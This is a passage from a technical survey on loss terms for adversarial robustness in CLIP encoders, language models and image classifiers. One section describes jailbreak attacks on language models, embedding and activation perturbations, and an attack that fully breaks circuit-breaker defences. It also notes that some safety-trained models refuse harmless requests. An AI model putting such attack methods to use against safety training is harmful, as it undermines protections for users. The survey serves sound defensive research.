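The guarantee doesn't extend to LLaVA, because FARE's loss constrains only one summary vector at the end of the encoder, while LLaVA uses a separate vector for each part of the image, taken from the second-to-last layer. The evidence that FARE protects LLaVA is therefore experimental. Constraining all the vectors took more memory and compute and brought no improvement.

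Schlarmann and colleagues fine-tuned a large CLIP encoder with each loss on ImageNet for two epochs, using ten PGD steps and the same optimiser settings. They tested both encoders with the first two attacks from AutoAttack, both versions of PGD. The "other" columns are averages over 13 datasets that neither encoder saw in fine-tuning.

| Loss and training budget | ImageNet clean (%) | ImageNet, 2/255 (%) | Other clean (%) | Other, 2/255 (%) | Other, 4/255 (%) |
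|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 74.9 | 0.0 | 73.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| TeCoA, 2/255 | 80.2 | 62.3 | 60.0 | 43.6 | 27.0 |
| FARE, 2/255 | 74.2 | 46.1 | 67.0 | 43.1 | 20.5 |
| TeCoA, 4/255 | 75.2 | 60.6 | 54.2 | 42.3 | 31.9 |
| FARE, 4/255 | 70.4 | 52.4 | 61.1 | 45.9 | 32.4 |

FARE keeps about seven points more clean accuracy than TeCoA on the unseen datasets. Their robustness there is similar, except that the FARE encoder trained at 2/255 falls well behind under the larger attack. TeCoA is far more robust on ImageNet, whose labels it used in training. The learning rate came from a search that used only FARE, which may favour FARE slightly.

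The choice of distance hardly matters. Replacing the squared $\ell_2$ distance with the $\ell_1$ distance when training a smaller encoder changed average accuracy on the unseen datasets by at most 0.2 points, on both clean and attacked inputs.

In LLaVA, both losses stopped an attack that tries to make the model output an exact sentence chosen by the attacker. At 4/255, the attack succeeded in all 150 attempts with the original encoder and in none with either encoder trained at that budget. Captions scored higher with FARE than with TeCoA. On COCO, LLaVA's caption score on clean images was 115.5 with the original encoder, 102.4 with FARE and 88.3 with TeCoA. Under a different attack at 4/255, which tries to spoil the captions, the scores were 3.1, 40.9 and 35.3, respectively.

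### What KL and feature terms each add

Three later studies add terms to a supervised loss and measure their effects separately.

*Pre-trained Model Guided Fine-Tuning for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduces PMG-AFT, which adds two KL terms to TeCoA. One term compares the current and original models' predictions on the same attacked image. The other is close to the KL term of TRADES and compares the current model's predictions on the attacked and clean images.

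*Finetune Like You Pretrain* (Xing, Wang and colleagues, 2026) replaces ImageNet with a million captioned images from the web. Its method, AdvFLYP, uses CLIP's own training loss, which matches each image to its caption among all the captions in the batch. It adds KL terms for the same two comparisons as PMG-AFT, and a corresponding feature distance for each.

*Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (Cui, Guan and Zhang, 2026) compares training runs that differ only in the loss term that keeps the model's output on attacked images close to the original model's output on clean images. The paper's own term, TRAG, is a weighted feature distance.

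The figures below are averages over 14 to 16 datasets. The PMG-AFT study used PGD-10 at 1/255, the AdvFLYP study used AutoAttack at 1/255, and the TRAG study used two of AutoAttack's attacks at 2/255, so only rows from the same study are comparable.

| Study | Added terms | Clean (%) | Robust (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PMG-AFT | None (TeCoA) | 46.99 | 26.96 |
| PMG-AFT | KL to the original model | 58.28 | 28.44 |
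| PMG-AFT | The same, plus KL to own clean output | 55.72 | 32.04 |
| AdvFLYP | None | 54.27 | 34.94 |
| AdvFLYP | KL terms | 53.86 | 37.40 |
| AdvFLYP | Feature terms | 57.50 | 35.01 |
| AdvFLYP | KL and feature terms | 55.84 | 37.74 |
| TRAG | KL to the original model | 54.81 | 34.91 |
| TRAG | Feature distance to the original model | 58.69 | 34.44 |
| TRAG | Both | 58.72 | 34.44 |
| TRAG | Weighted feature distance | 59.60 | 35.09 |

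In PMG-AFT, the KL to the original model adds 11.3 points of clean accuracy but only 1.5 points of robust accuracy. The TRADES-like term adds 3.6 points of robust accuracy but lowers clean accuracy by 2.6 points. In the other two studies, feature terms mostly help clean accuracy, while KL terms do slightly or clearly better on robustness. AdvFLYP always uses its two comparisons together, so its results don't show which matters more.

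By contrast, feature matching did poorly in PMG-AFT's own tests. Replacing its KL to the original model with a squared distance on features gave 38.32% clean and 22.90% robust accuracy, worse than having no added term. Xing and colleagues think feature terms help in their case because noisy web images distort the embeddings. That can't be the whole explanation, because feature matching also worked well in the TRAG experiments, which used ImageNet. The difference more likely comes from the target. PMG-AFT takes its target from the original model's output on the attacked image, which the attack may also have distorted, whereas TRAG uses the clean image.

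PMG-AFT's robust accuracy figures are too high in absolute terms. Undefended CLIP kept 17.38% accuracy under the paper's PGD-10 attack but only 1.74% under AutoAttack. PMG-AFT fell from 31.95% to 17.91% and TeCoA from 26.96% to 10.33%, so PMG-AFT was still more robust than TeCoA.

### Why matching predictions protects less

Cui and colleagues explain the difference by looking at how far the embedding drifts. Let $\Delta$ be the attacked embedding minus the original clean one, with both rescaled to length 1. Feature matching penalises $\|\Delta\|^2$, which treats every direction alike. For small drifts, the KL divergence from the original prediction is approximately

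$$\frac{1}{4\tau^2}\sum_{i,j} p_i p_j\big[(s_i-s_j)\cdot\Delta\big]^2$$

where $s_i$ is the rescaled embedding of caption $i$ and $p_i$ is the original model's probability for it. These are the pair weights of the decoupled KL loss, so the penalty again nearly vanishes when the original model is confident. It also covers only directions that separate the listed captions.

TRAG's weighting is a compromise between the two. It penalises every direction in which the text encoder's output moves when the input to a class name changes slightly, giving larger weights to those in which it moves more. In the controlled comparison, this raised clean accuracy by 0.9 points and robust accuracy by 0.7 points over ordinary feature matching.

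The limits of prediction matching are clearest in LLaVA. Cui and colleagues trained each large encoder on ImageNet at 2/255, then put it into LLaVA without further training. AGFT, another method in the table, replaces the labels with softened predictions from the original model.

| Method | Zero-shot clean (%) | Zero-shot robust (%) | LLaVA captions, clean | LLaVA captions, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
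| TeCoA | 64.12 | 39.99 | 101.94 | 40.41 |
| PMG-AFT | 63.85 | 43.40 | 93.12 | 35.78 |
| AGFT | 67.37 | 46.78 | 102.91 | 38.43 |
| FARE | 69.06 | 45.03 | 115.67 | 70.05 |
| TRAG | 70.78 | 49.54 | 116.15 | 73.47 |

AGFT is more robust than FARE at classification, but its captions under attack are no better than TeCoA's, evidently because predictions over class names preserve too little of what LLaVA needs. Each method here used its own training settings, which also affect the results, so the table does not isolate the loss as the previous one did. For example, with a smaller encoder, Cui and colleagues' plain feature term beat FARE by 5.1 points of robust accuracy, probably in part because their training also kept TeCoA's cross-entropy.

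Some published figures are hard to reconcile. At 1/255, Xing and colleagues measured 20.97% average accuracy under AutoAttack for FARE and 32.17% for TeCoA, while Cui and colleagues found both near 38.5%. Xing and colleagues trained FARE with two PGD steps instead of ten, which may have been too few. The gap is larger for TGA-ZSR, which aligns the model's attention maps with those of the original model. In one study, its average accuracy was 37.93% under PGD-10 but 0.07% under AutoAttack. In the other, it was 37.66% under two of AutoAttack's attacks. Either the remaining two attacks succeed on almost every input, which would mean severe gradient masking, or the two trained networks differ greatly.

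### CLIP's text encoder and training from scratch

FARE's loss also works on text. *Robustness in Both Domains* (Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann et al., 2025) introduces LEAF, which trains a text encoder to keep its embedding of a slightly misspelled sentence close to the original encoder's embedding of the correct one. LEAF limits the number of changed characters instead of the size of pixel changes. The image and text encoders can be trained separately because each stays close to its original embeddings in the shared space.

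On AG-News, a set of news articles sorted by topic, LEAF raised accuracy under one-character attacks from 44.5% to 63.3%. Training on random changes gave about half of this gain. The choice of which changes to allow mattered more for preserving the model's existing abilities. Without restrictions, clean ImageNet accuracy fell from 74.7% to 65.5%, because the text encoder also supplies the class embeddings. Forbidding changes that create new English words avoided most of this loss in accuracy. Turning one word into another changes the meaning, and the loss function would otherwise train the encoder to ignore the difference.

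A model trained adversarially from the start has no earlier abilities to preserve. *Double Visual Defense* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) trained a CLIP model this way on web data, without a feature or KL term. The model reached 74.8% clean ImageNet accuracy and 60.0% under attack at 4/255, compared with 74.9% and 42.5% for TeCoA and 70.8% and 35.4% for FARE. However, it also used a larger network, higher-resolution images, different data and an extra captioning loss, so the comparison is weak evidence about the loss terms. Fine-tuning a pretrained model takes far less compute. FARE's fine-tuning took about 0.2% of the compute used to train the original CLIP.

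### Perturbing a language model's embeddings

Safety training teaches language models to refuse harmful requests, but specially crafted prompts, called *jailbreaks*, can bypass it. Adversarial training on jailbreaks is slow because text is discrete, so an attacker can't adjust a word slightly along a gradient and has to search through combinations of tokens, the units into which the model splits text. R2D2, an early method of this kind, adds optimised strings of tokens to harmful requests during training.

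*Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux et al., 2024) perturbs the token embeddings instead, so it can use ordinary PGD with a limit on how far each embedding may move. Its training took 299 times less compute than R2D2.

For a harmful request $x$ with a refusal $y$ and a harmful reply $\hat y$, the safety part of the loss is

$$-\log f(y\,|\,x+\delta) + \log f(\hat y\,|\,x+\delta)$$

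where $f$ gives the probability of a reply and $\delta$ is the perturbation that makes $\hat y$ most likely. The first term raises the probability of the refusal and the second lowers that of the harmful reply. If these probabilities are 0.2 and 0.3 under attack, the terms are 1.61 and −1.20. Cutting the harmful reply's probability to 0.001 lowers the second term to −6.91, and it can keep falling without limit. Xhonneux and colleagues therefore sharply reduce each term's gradient once it passes a set value.

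Unlike the usual inner maximisation, this attack is targeted. It optimises for a particular harmful reply rather than directly minimising the probability of refusal. This is closer to what a real attacker wants, which is a useful answer and not just the absence of a refusal.

### Preserving ordinary behaviour

A model could satisfy the safety part by refusing everything, so training needs another term on ordinary requests. The simplest choice is cross-entropy on good replies, as in R2D2 and Xhonneux and colleagues' main method. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) describes the general objective in the same way, as an adversarial loss plus a utility loss. Another choice is a KL divergence to the original model $f_0$ on an ordinary request $b$:

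$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(f_0(\cdot\,|\,b)\,\|\,f(\cdot\,|\,b)\big)$$

In practice, this compares the two models' probabilities for each next token. It looks like the KL term in TRADES but compares different things:

| Term | Target | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| TRADES | Current model, clean input | Current model, attacked input |
| FARE | Original model, clean input | Current model, attacked input |
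| PMG-AFT, KL to the original | Original model, attacked input | Current model, attacked input |
| Language-model KL | Original model, ordinary request | Current model, same request |

The language-model term involves no attack and adds no robustness. It is zero before fine-tuning begins, when the model is still vulnerable, and then limits the changes that the safety part of the loss causes to the model's other outputs. In TRADES, by contrast, only the KL term trains for robustness. The language-model term also uses a frozen original model, whose output can't move towards the current model's, whereas the clean prediction in TRADES can move towards the adversarial one.

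A second method by Xhonneux and colleagues, CAPO, makes do without ordinary requests. It measures how much the refusal has gained on the harmful reply since fine-tuning began:

$$h = \log\frac{f(y\,|\,x+\delta)}{f_0(y\,|\,x)} - \log\frac{f(\hat y\,|\,x+\delta)}{f_0(\hat y\,|\,x)}$$

The loss is $(h-c)^2$ for a fixed target $c$, so it rises again once the gain $h$ exceeds $c$. The original model receives the request without the perturbation, because perturbing its input too made training unstable. Xhonneux and colleagues describe the loss as an implicit KL penalty towards the original model. But the penalty applies only to harmful requests, so it protects ordinary behaviour indirectly.

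They also showed that earlier tests had hidden *over-refusal*, the refusal of harmless requests. Researchers had tested safety with the formatting that chat models normally receive, but usefulness without it. When both tests used the formatting, the R2D2 model often refused harmless questions, and the new methods caused substantially fewer refusals. In their best results, no attack succeeded, but the test had only 40 harmful requests, so the true attack success rate could still be around 7%.

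### Perturbing hidden activations

*Latent adversarial training* applies the perturbation inside the network. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) perturb the activations at four evenly spaced layers, each with its own $\ell_2$ budget. They change only the activations for the request, not the reply. They reason that later layers represent more abstract features, so an attack there may find harmful behaviour that no small change to the input would trigger.

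They combined this with embedding perturbations and the same kind of safety loss. For Llama-3-8B, they also penalised KL divergence from the original model on ordinary conversations. The control was refusal training without perturbations.

| Measure | Original (%) | Refusal training (%) | With both perturbations (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge test (MMLU) | 63.8 | 63.9 | 61.3 |
| Harmless requests answered | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.8 |
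| Attack success: requests rewritten by another model | 8.9 | 14.3 | 3.3 |
| Attack success: start of the reply supplied | 48.8 | 13.5 | 6.8 |
| Attack success: optimised suffix | 19.7 | 3.9 | 0.9 |
| Attack success: many examples plus suffix | 16.5 | 3.3 | 0.0 |

Ordinary refusal training already prevents many harmful replies, except to rewritten requests. Adding the perturbations at least halves the remaining attack success rates and lowers the knowledge score by 2.6 points, with almost no over-refusal. These success rates may be too high, since Sheshadri and colleagues estimate that in some cases most of the replies the automatic grader marked as harmful were not harmful. However, they also found some jailbreaks by hand that still worked.

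For Llama-2-7B, they tested embedding perturbations with and without latent perturbations. Adding the latent perturbations gave the best average robustness and raised the share of harmless requests answered from 94.4% to 96.2%, but the standard errors were 2.8 and 1.6 points, so that difference could be chance. The R2D2 model answered 93.8%, and the original model 97.6%.

The value of the KL term is less clear. Sheshadri and colleagues say it generally worked better than fine-tuning on ordinary conversations, but their main results don't isolate its effect because they used the KL term for Llama-3 and fine-tuning for Llama-2. The choice of attack had a more visible effect. Replacing the targeted attack with one that only makes the desired reply less likely gave similar robustness to some jailbreaks and much worse robustness to others.

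Later work has kept the two-part structure. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) describes MixAT, which adds some attacks on real tokens to continuous attacks, with a similar running time. The paper also reviews a regulariser derived from a theory of how models learn from examples in a prompt.

### Redirecting harmful activations

A representation-level loss can target harmful content without searching for an attack. With $h$ and $h_0$ as the activations of the current and original models, $x$ as harmful text and $b$ as ordinary text, a typical form is

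$$\max\big(0,\,\cos(h(x),h_0(x))\big) + \beta\,\big\|h(b)-h_0(b)\big\|_2$$

The first term pushes the activations on harmful text away from their original direction until they are at least perpendicular to it. If the original activation on a harmful sentence is (3, 4), a new activation of (6, 8) has the full penalty of 1, while (4, −3) has none. The second term keeps the activations on ordinary text close to their original values, as a feature loss does in CLIP. Redirecting the harmful activations is meant to stop even attacks that never appeared in training, on the assumption that different jailbreaks lead to similar harmful activations.

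Zou and colleagues (2024) developed this approach in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* and found that the model's activations often grew much longer after redirection. The first term doesn't prevent this because it uses only the cosine. They also found that removing the part of the loss that preserves existing refusals made the model more robust but less capable.

Their model also seemed to withstand embedding attacks with perturbations of unlimited size. Athalye and colleagues had noted that, in image classifiers, resistance to unlimited attacks is a warning sign of gradient masking. Schwinn (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, made a few simple changes to the embedding attack and reached a 100% success rate. Such an attack needs access to the model's internals, and its vectors need not correspond to any text a user could type. The result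 therefore refutes the claim that the model resists embedding attacks, but does not show how well it resists written jailbreaks.

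## Which losses improve robust accuracy in fair comparisons

Papers that propose a new loss for image classifiers often change the network, the training schedule or the data as well, so the reported gain has several causes. A fair comparison retrains every loss with the same network, data and schedule, tunes each with similar effort, and tests them all with AutoAttack. Few studies do all of this, but one that comes close found that the KL term of TRADES adds one to three points of robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, far less than extra data can add.

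### How the baseline caught up

Leslie Rice, Eric Wong and Zico Kolter showed in 2020 that accuracy under attack usually peaks soon after the first drop in the learning rate and then declines. When they stopped training at the peak, plain adversarial training matched TRADES and nearly all the other methods that researchers had thought were better. Part of the newer methods' apparent advantage had come from comparing them with baselines that had been trained for too long.

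*Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (Pang et al., 2021) compared the training settings of dozens of published methods and found that basic choices, such as weight decay and the training schedule, varied widely. On CIFAR-10, a slightly different weight decay could lower robust accuracy by over seven points, more than most new losses add.

Gowal and colleagues compared plain cross-entropy, TRADES and MART in the same adversarial training set-up, with and without extra unlabelled images. TRADES beat plain cross-entropy even though all three losses used early stopping. MART looked strong under PGD-20 but not under stronger attacks.

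RobustBench lists several CIFAR-10 models from this period that share an architecture, the WRN-34-20, and use no extra data:

| Model | Clean (%) | Robust (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training with early stopping (Rice) | 85.34 | 53.42 |
| LBGAT | 88.70 | 53.57 |
| Hypersphere embedding | 85.14 | 53.74 |
| TRADES with tuned settings (*Bag of Tricks*) | 86.43 | 54.39 |
| TRADES with weight averaging and a smooth activation (Gowal) | 85.64 | 56.82 |

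Plain adversarial training and the tuned TRADES model differ by only one point of robust accuracy. Gowal and colleagues' model beats that TRADES model by 2.4 points with the same kind of loss, so the rest of the recipe matters more here than the choice of loss. The leaderboard also slightly overstates how well the plain loss performs, since Rice and colleagues' model is level with the TRADES model that Zhang and colleagues released (53.08%) but uses a network twice as wide.

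These corrections have since become routine. Recent comparisons set one weight decay for every method, and some choose the checkpoint on held-out images.

### Retraining several losses under one recipe

Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*, trained two networks with plain adversarial training, TRADES and MART. They propose a module that rescales activations and use the three losses only as baselines, so they had no stake in which performed best. Every run lasted 100 epochs and used ten PGD steps at 8/255. Each cell gives clean accuracy followed by AutoAttack accuracy, in percent.

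| Network and dataset | Plain | TRADES | MART |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 85.04 / 44.28 | 84.02 / 46.98 | 81.92 / 45.88 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 59.26 / 21.26 | 59.02 / 23.05 | 57.92 / 22.19 |
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | 50.33 / 16.42 | 49.95 / 14.80 | 48.05 / 16.92 |
| WRN-34-10, CIFAR-10 | 87.57 / 48.18 | 86.39 / 49.33 | 86.79 / 48.51 |
| WRN-34-10, CIFAR-100 | 62.71 / 23.70 | 61.88 / 25.51 | 61.39 / 23.96 |
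| WRN-34-10, Tiny ImageNet | 52.78 / 18.79 | 53.96 / 18.20 | 52.06 / 19.31 |

On the two CIFAR datasets, TRADES improves robust accuracy by 1.2 to 2.7 points over plain adversarial training and loses at most 1.2 points of clean accuracy. MART improves robust accuracy by less and usually loses more clean accuracy. In three of the four CIFAR rows, it is below TRADES on both measures.

On Tiny ImageNet, TRADES has the lowest robust accuracy with both networks. Measured by PGD-20 alone, it would have appeared more robust than plain adversarial training, by 0.4 points with the ResNet-18 and 1.3 with the larger network. The reversal could be a mild form of the gradient masking that Li and colleagues found in TRADES on datasets with many classes, or the value of $\beta$ may suit CIFAR better.

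TRADES's lead also depends heavily on who trains the baseline. With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the lead is 2.7 points here and 6.1 points in the experiments of Waseda and colleagues, where the plain model was almost two points weaker and the TRADES model was 1.6 points stronger.

The module that Gonçalves and colleagues propose adds two loss terms. During training, it produces an amplified and an attenuated version of the activations. One term requires the attenuated version to have a lower cross-entropy than the amplified one, and the other pulls the clean and attacked logits together and away from the amplified logits. Adding the module to plain adversarial training of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 raised accuracy by 9.5 points under PGD-20 but only 3.0 under AutoAttack. The module also changed the ranking of the losses on the WRN-34-10, where TRADES trailed plain adversarial training by 0.2 points,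 though it still led by 2.0 on the ResNet-18. A loss's advantage on one architecture may therefore disappear on a slightly different one.

*A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) covers far more architectures, but it fine-tunes pretrained networks. It compares TRADES with plain adversarial training on 40 networks and six small datasets, including aircraft, flowers and satellite images, with settings tuned separately for each combination. Both losses use the same ten-step attack, which maximises cross-entropy with a perturbation limit of 4/255. The comparison therefore tests only the loss used to update the weights, without the KL attack that TRADES normally uses.

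Overall, TRADES did better than plain adversarial training after 50 epochs of full fine-tuning, and its advantage grew with network size. It helped convolutional and hybrid networks most, while the two losses performed about equally on networks built from attention layers. In the published rankings, the small network EdgeNeXt averaged 48.9% accuracy across all datasets and types of test with TRADES, and 42.9% with plain adversarial training.

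That average covers clean images, three kinds of AutoAttack and common corruptions such as blur and noise, so it does not show how much of the six-point difference comes from $\ell_\infty$ robustness. The study also reports that adversarially pretrained networks tended to do best when fine-tuned with a different loss from the one used in pretraining. But all five of those networks had been pretrained with plain adversarial training, so switching always meant moving to TRADES. The finding may therefore reflect the general advantage of TRADES rather than a benefit from switching losses.

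Pan and Yao's benchmark allows a similar comparison for one-step training. Apart from NuAT on CIFAR-10, the methods known mainly for an output, gradient or linearity penalty did not lead. FGSM-PGI, which starts each attack from gradient information saved earlier in training, reached 49.89% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, 26.29% on CIFAR-100 and 19.55% on Tiny ImageNet. GradAlign was 0.9 to 1.9 points less robust and took about twice as long on CIFAR, but FGSM-PGI used more memory, with 18.6 GB on Tiny ImageNet against GradAlign's 6.8 GB. LIET, which removes label information during training, did slightly better than FGSM-PGI at 49.99%, 26.64% and 19.88%, though Pan and Yao helped to develop it.

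Pan and Yao's most striking result concerns weight averaging rather than an added loss term. Multi-step adversarial training had 44.33% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 without weight averaging and 50.49% with it, for about 1% more training time. Clean accuracy fell from 85.35% to 82.36%. Robust accuracy rose by 5.5 points on CIFAR-100 and 2.7 on Tiny ImageNet. Some of the gain may be due to label smoothing. Pan and Yao say they applied both averaging and label smoothing to every method, yet they list a run without averaging, which may have lacked label smoothing too. Waseda and colleagues found smaller gains from averaging, between 1.0 and 3.3 points.

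### What moved the leaderboards

The leaders in April 2026 still used familiar losses. RobustBench supplies the CIFAR-10 figures below, RobustBench those for CIFAR-100, and Bunzel the ImageNet result.

| Dataset | Leading model | Training loss | Clean (%) | Robust (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | WRN-94-16, 300 million generated images (Bartoldson, 2024) | TRADES | 93.68 | 73.71 |
| CIFAR-100 | WRN-70-16, 50 million generated images (Wang, 2023) | TRADES | 75.22 | 42.66 |
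| ImageNet | Swin-L with the MeanSparse operator (Amini, 2024) | Plain adversarial training | 78.80 | 62.12 |

MeanSparse is an operator, added after training, that removes small variations of the features around their mean. Bunzel also calls a MeanSparse network the most robust CIFAR-10 model because it has the highest AutoAttack score, 75.28%. However, RobustBench is meant to track the best known robust accuracy, and it treats attacks designed for a particular model as a complement to AutoAttack. Such an attack lowered the network's accuracy to 73.10%, just under the 73.71% of the same network without the operator. Attacks of this kind had the same effect on a second CIFAR-10 model and on a CIFAR-100 model. The ImageNet figure in the table is an AutoAttack score, so it may be too high for the same reason.

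Some pairs of leaderboard entries differ mainly in one respect. They are not controlled experiments, but they give a sense of scale.

| Change | Setting | Clean (%) | Robust (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra real images | CIFAR-10, WRN-70-16, TRADES | 85.29 → 91.10 | 57.14 → 65.87 |
| WRN-28-10 to WRN-70-16 | CIFAR-10, 100 million generated images | 87.50 → 88.74 | 63.38 → 66.10 |
| WRN-28-10 to WRN-70-16 | CIFAR-100, 50 million generated images | 72.58 → 75.22 | 38.77 → 42.66 |
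| Adversarial weight perturbation | CIFAR-100, WRN-34-10, LBGAT | 60.64 → 62.99 | 29.33 → 31.20 |
| AutoAugment image alterations | CIFAR-100, WRN-34-10, improved KL | 65.76 → 65.93 | 31.91 → 32.52 |
| Improved KL instead of KL | CIFAR-10, WRN-28-10, 20 million generated images | 92.44 → 92.16 | 67.31 → 67.73 |

Extra data makes the largest difference, and changing the KL term makes the smallest. Both the number and the quality of generated images matter. A WRN-70-16 reached 57.14% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with no extra images and 66.10% with 100 million images from an earlier generator. Zekai Wang and colleagues then used images from a better diffusion model and reached 70.69% with only 50 million.

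In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Brian Bartoldson and colleagues fitted curves that predict robust accuracy from model size, dataset size and the quality of generated images. The curves level off near 90% on CIFAR-10. From a small test on images that had fooled their best model, they estimated that people have a similar limit, because some attacked images no longer clearly show their original class.

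Pan and Yao are wary of scores from models trained on huge generated datasets. They argue that with hundreds of millions of images, the boundary between training and test data can blur, which would make robustness look better than it is. This would matter less when comparing two losses using the same training images.

The leaderboards also contain a nearly matched test of KL against another distance. *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, a 2022 paper by Tianyu Pang and colleagues, replaces the KL divergence with a distance metric. *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness*, from 2021, keeps TRADES. Both have entries with one million generated images and the same two architectures:

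| Dataset and network | TRADES, clean / robust (%) | Distance metric, clean / robust (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WRN-28-10 | 87.33 / 60.73 | 88.61 / 61.04 |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-70-16 | 88.54 / 64.20 | 89.01 / 63.35 |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-28-10 | 62.41 / 32.06 | 63.66 / 31.08 |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-70-16 | 63.56 / 34.64 | 65.56 / 33.05 |

The distance metric has higher clean accuracy in every row and lower robust accuracy in three of them. The two groups' recipes differ in other ways, but these results look more like the usual trade-off between clean and robust accuracy than evidence of a better loss.

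### Why ImageNet recipes mostly use plain adversarial training

Compute is one reason. With $K$ attack steps, plain adversarial training needs about $K+1$ forward and backward passes per batch. TRADES needs at least one more, because the weight update also uses the clean images. One extra pass adds about 9% to the compute with ten steps but a third with two steps, and leading ImageNet recipes take only two or three. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* notes that existing implementations of TRADES also keep two forward passes in memory, which limits the size of the network or the batch.

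TRADES has also done worse on datasets with many classes. Qin and colleagues reported in 2019 that they could not get competitive ImageNet results with it. This is weak evidence, since better settings might have worked, but it is consistent with later results on the 200-class Tiny ImageNet from Gonçalves and colleagues and from Li and colleagues.

In the fine-tuning study, by contrast, TRADES worked best on the largest networks, which had 80 to 90 million parameters. But the datasets were small, and the attention-based networks common in robust ImageNet models showed no advantage. None of these studies trained networks with both losses on the full ImageNet with a tuned $\beta$, so they don't show whether plain adversarial training is better there or just easier to run.

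Habit may also play a part, because a team that starts from an existing recipe inherits its loss. The five adversarially pretrained ImageNet networks in the fine-tuning study all came from plain adversarial training.

### The clean accuracy that robust models give up

Robustness papers usually compare a new model's clean accuracy with that of other robust models. This doesn't show how much adversarial training lowers clean accuracy. Bunzel therefore compared 186 RobustBench entries with ordinary networks of the same or a similar architecture. The table leaves out the track for $\ell_2$ attacks.

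| Dataset | Average clean accuracy of robust models (%) | Gap to similar ordinary networks (points) | Gap, exact architecture only (points) | Average clean accuracy of the ten most robust (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 87.49 | −7.59 | −7.92 | 93.65 |
| CIFAR-100 | 66.61 | −17.47 | −13.96 | 74.87 |
| ImageNet | 73.12 | −8.52 | −8.52 | 77.94 |

Only ten of the 38 CIFAR-100 models have an exact match, and the gap shrinks by 3.5 points when the comparison includes only those ten, so it is the least certain of the three gaps. The ImageNet gap is probably too small, because Bunzel took the ordinary accuracies for standard architectures from their original training recipes rather than improved ones.

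Recent robust models lose less clean accuracy than earlier ones. On CIFAR-10, a normally trained WRN-28-10 has about 96.0% clean accuracy, and Wang and colleagues' TRADES model with 20 million generated images has 92.44%, which is 3.6 points lower. The MART entry with the same architecture and extra real images has 87.50%. On ImageNet, the average clean accuracy of robust models rose from 62.56% for those published in 2019 to 77.35% for those published in 2024.

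Bunzel's figures can't show which losses are responsible for the remaining gap, because the entries also differ in everything else. By the same figures, a new loss that adds one point of clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 recovers perhaps only a fourteenth of the drop that adversarial training typically causes there.

### Typical gains by type of term

The next table gives the change in percentage points for each kind of term against the closest available baseline. The figures for TRADES and MART come from Gonçalves and colleagues, those for the improved KL loss from Cui and colleagues, those for one-step training from Pan and Yao, and those for logit pairing from Mosbach and colleagues. For feature distances, the table compares AR-AT with TRADES in the experiments of Waseda and colleagues. The last two methods are the gradient penalty of Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues, on ImageNet, and the LLR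 of Qin and colleagues, on CIFAR-10.

| Type of term | Baseline | AutoAttack accuracy | Clean accuracy | Added cost | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL between outputs (TRADES) | Plain adversarial training | +1.2 to +2.7 on CIFAR; −0.6 to −1.6 on Tiny ImageNet | −1.2 to +1.2 | At least one more pass; more memory | Gradient masking at low β with many classes |
| Weighted KL (MART) | Plain adversarial training | +0.3 to +1.6 | −0.7 to −3.1 | Similar to TRADES | PGD overstates its robustness |
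| Improved KL | KL | +1.6 without generated images; about +0.4 with them | −0.3 to +2.9 | Small; more weights to tune | Gain shrinks with more data |
| Squared distance between logits | Same training without pairing | −2.3 to +3.2, under strong PGD only | −4 to −17 on Tiny ImageNet | One more pass if training otherwise uses only attacked images | Gradient masking |
| Feature distance (AR-AT) | TRADES | −2.7 to +0.5 | +6.6 to +14.9 | Separate normalisation layers; choice of layers | Depends on batch normalisation |
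| Input-gradient penalty | Plain adversarial training | −2.6 to −4.5 | +0.6 to +1.3 | Negative: 37% less time per batch than three-step training | Fails with ReLU on ImageNet; weaker at large budgets |
| Local linearity (LLR) | Plain adversarial training | +2.3, under a multi-targeted attack | +1.7 | Fewer attack steps, but a gradient penalty | No gain at 16/255 on ImageNet |
| Gradient alignment (GradAlign) | N-FGSM | −0.9 to +0.5 | −2.1 to +1.4 | 2.7 to 4.4 times the training time | Expensive on larger images |
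| Output penalty in one-step training (GAT, NuAT) | N-FGSM | +1.4 to +2.3 on CIFAR-10; −2.8 to −10.5 on CIFAR-100 | −0.6 to +12.3 | 1.4 to 1.5 times the training time | Large losses with more classes |

The baselines differ, so the rows should not be read as a ranking. AR-AT, for instance, starts from TRADES, which is already more robust than plain adversarial training in the same experiments.

### Random seeds and tuning

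Many of the differences in these tables are close to the variation between identical runs. In Pan and Yao's CIFAR-10 results, the standard deviation of AutoAttack accuracy across three seeds is between 0.1 and 0.6 points for most methods that train reliably. If it is 0.4 for each of two methods, with three runs each, the 95% confidence interval for their difference is about ±0.9 points. Even with a standard deviation of 0.15, the interval is about ±0.3. The 0.4-point gain from the improved KL loss on generated images is therefore plausible but small for an average of three runs, and a single run could not establish it.

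Averages can also hide failed runs, as they probably did for ELLE on CIFAR-10. For such a method, the share of failed runs is more informative than the average.

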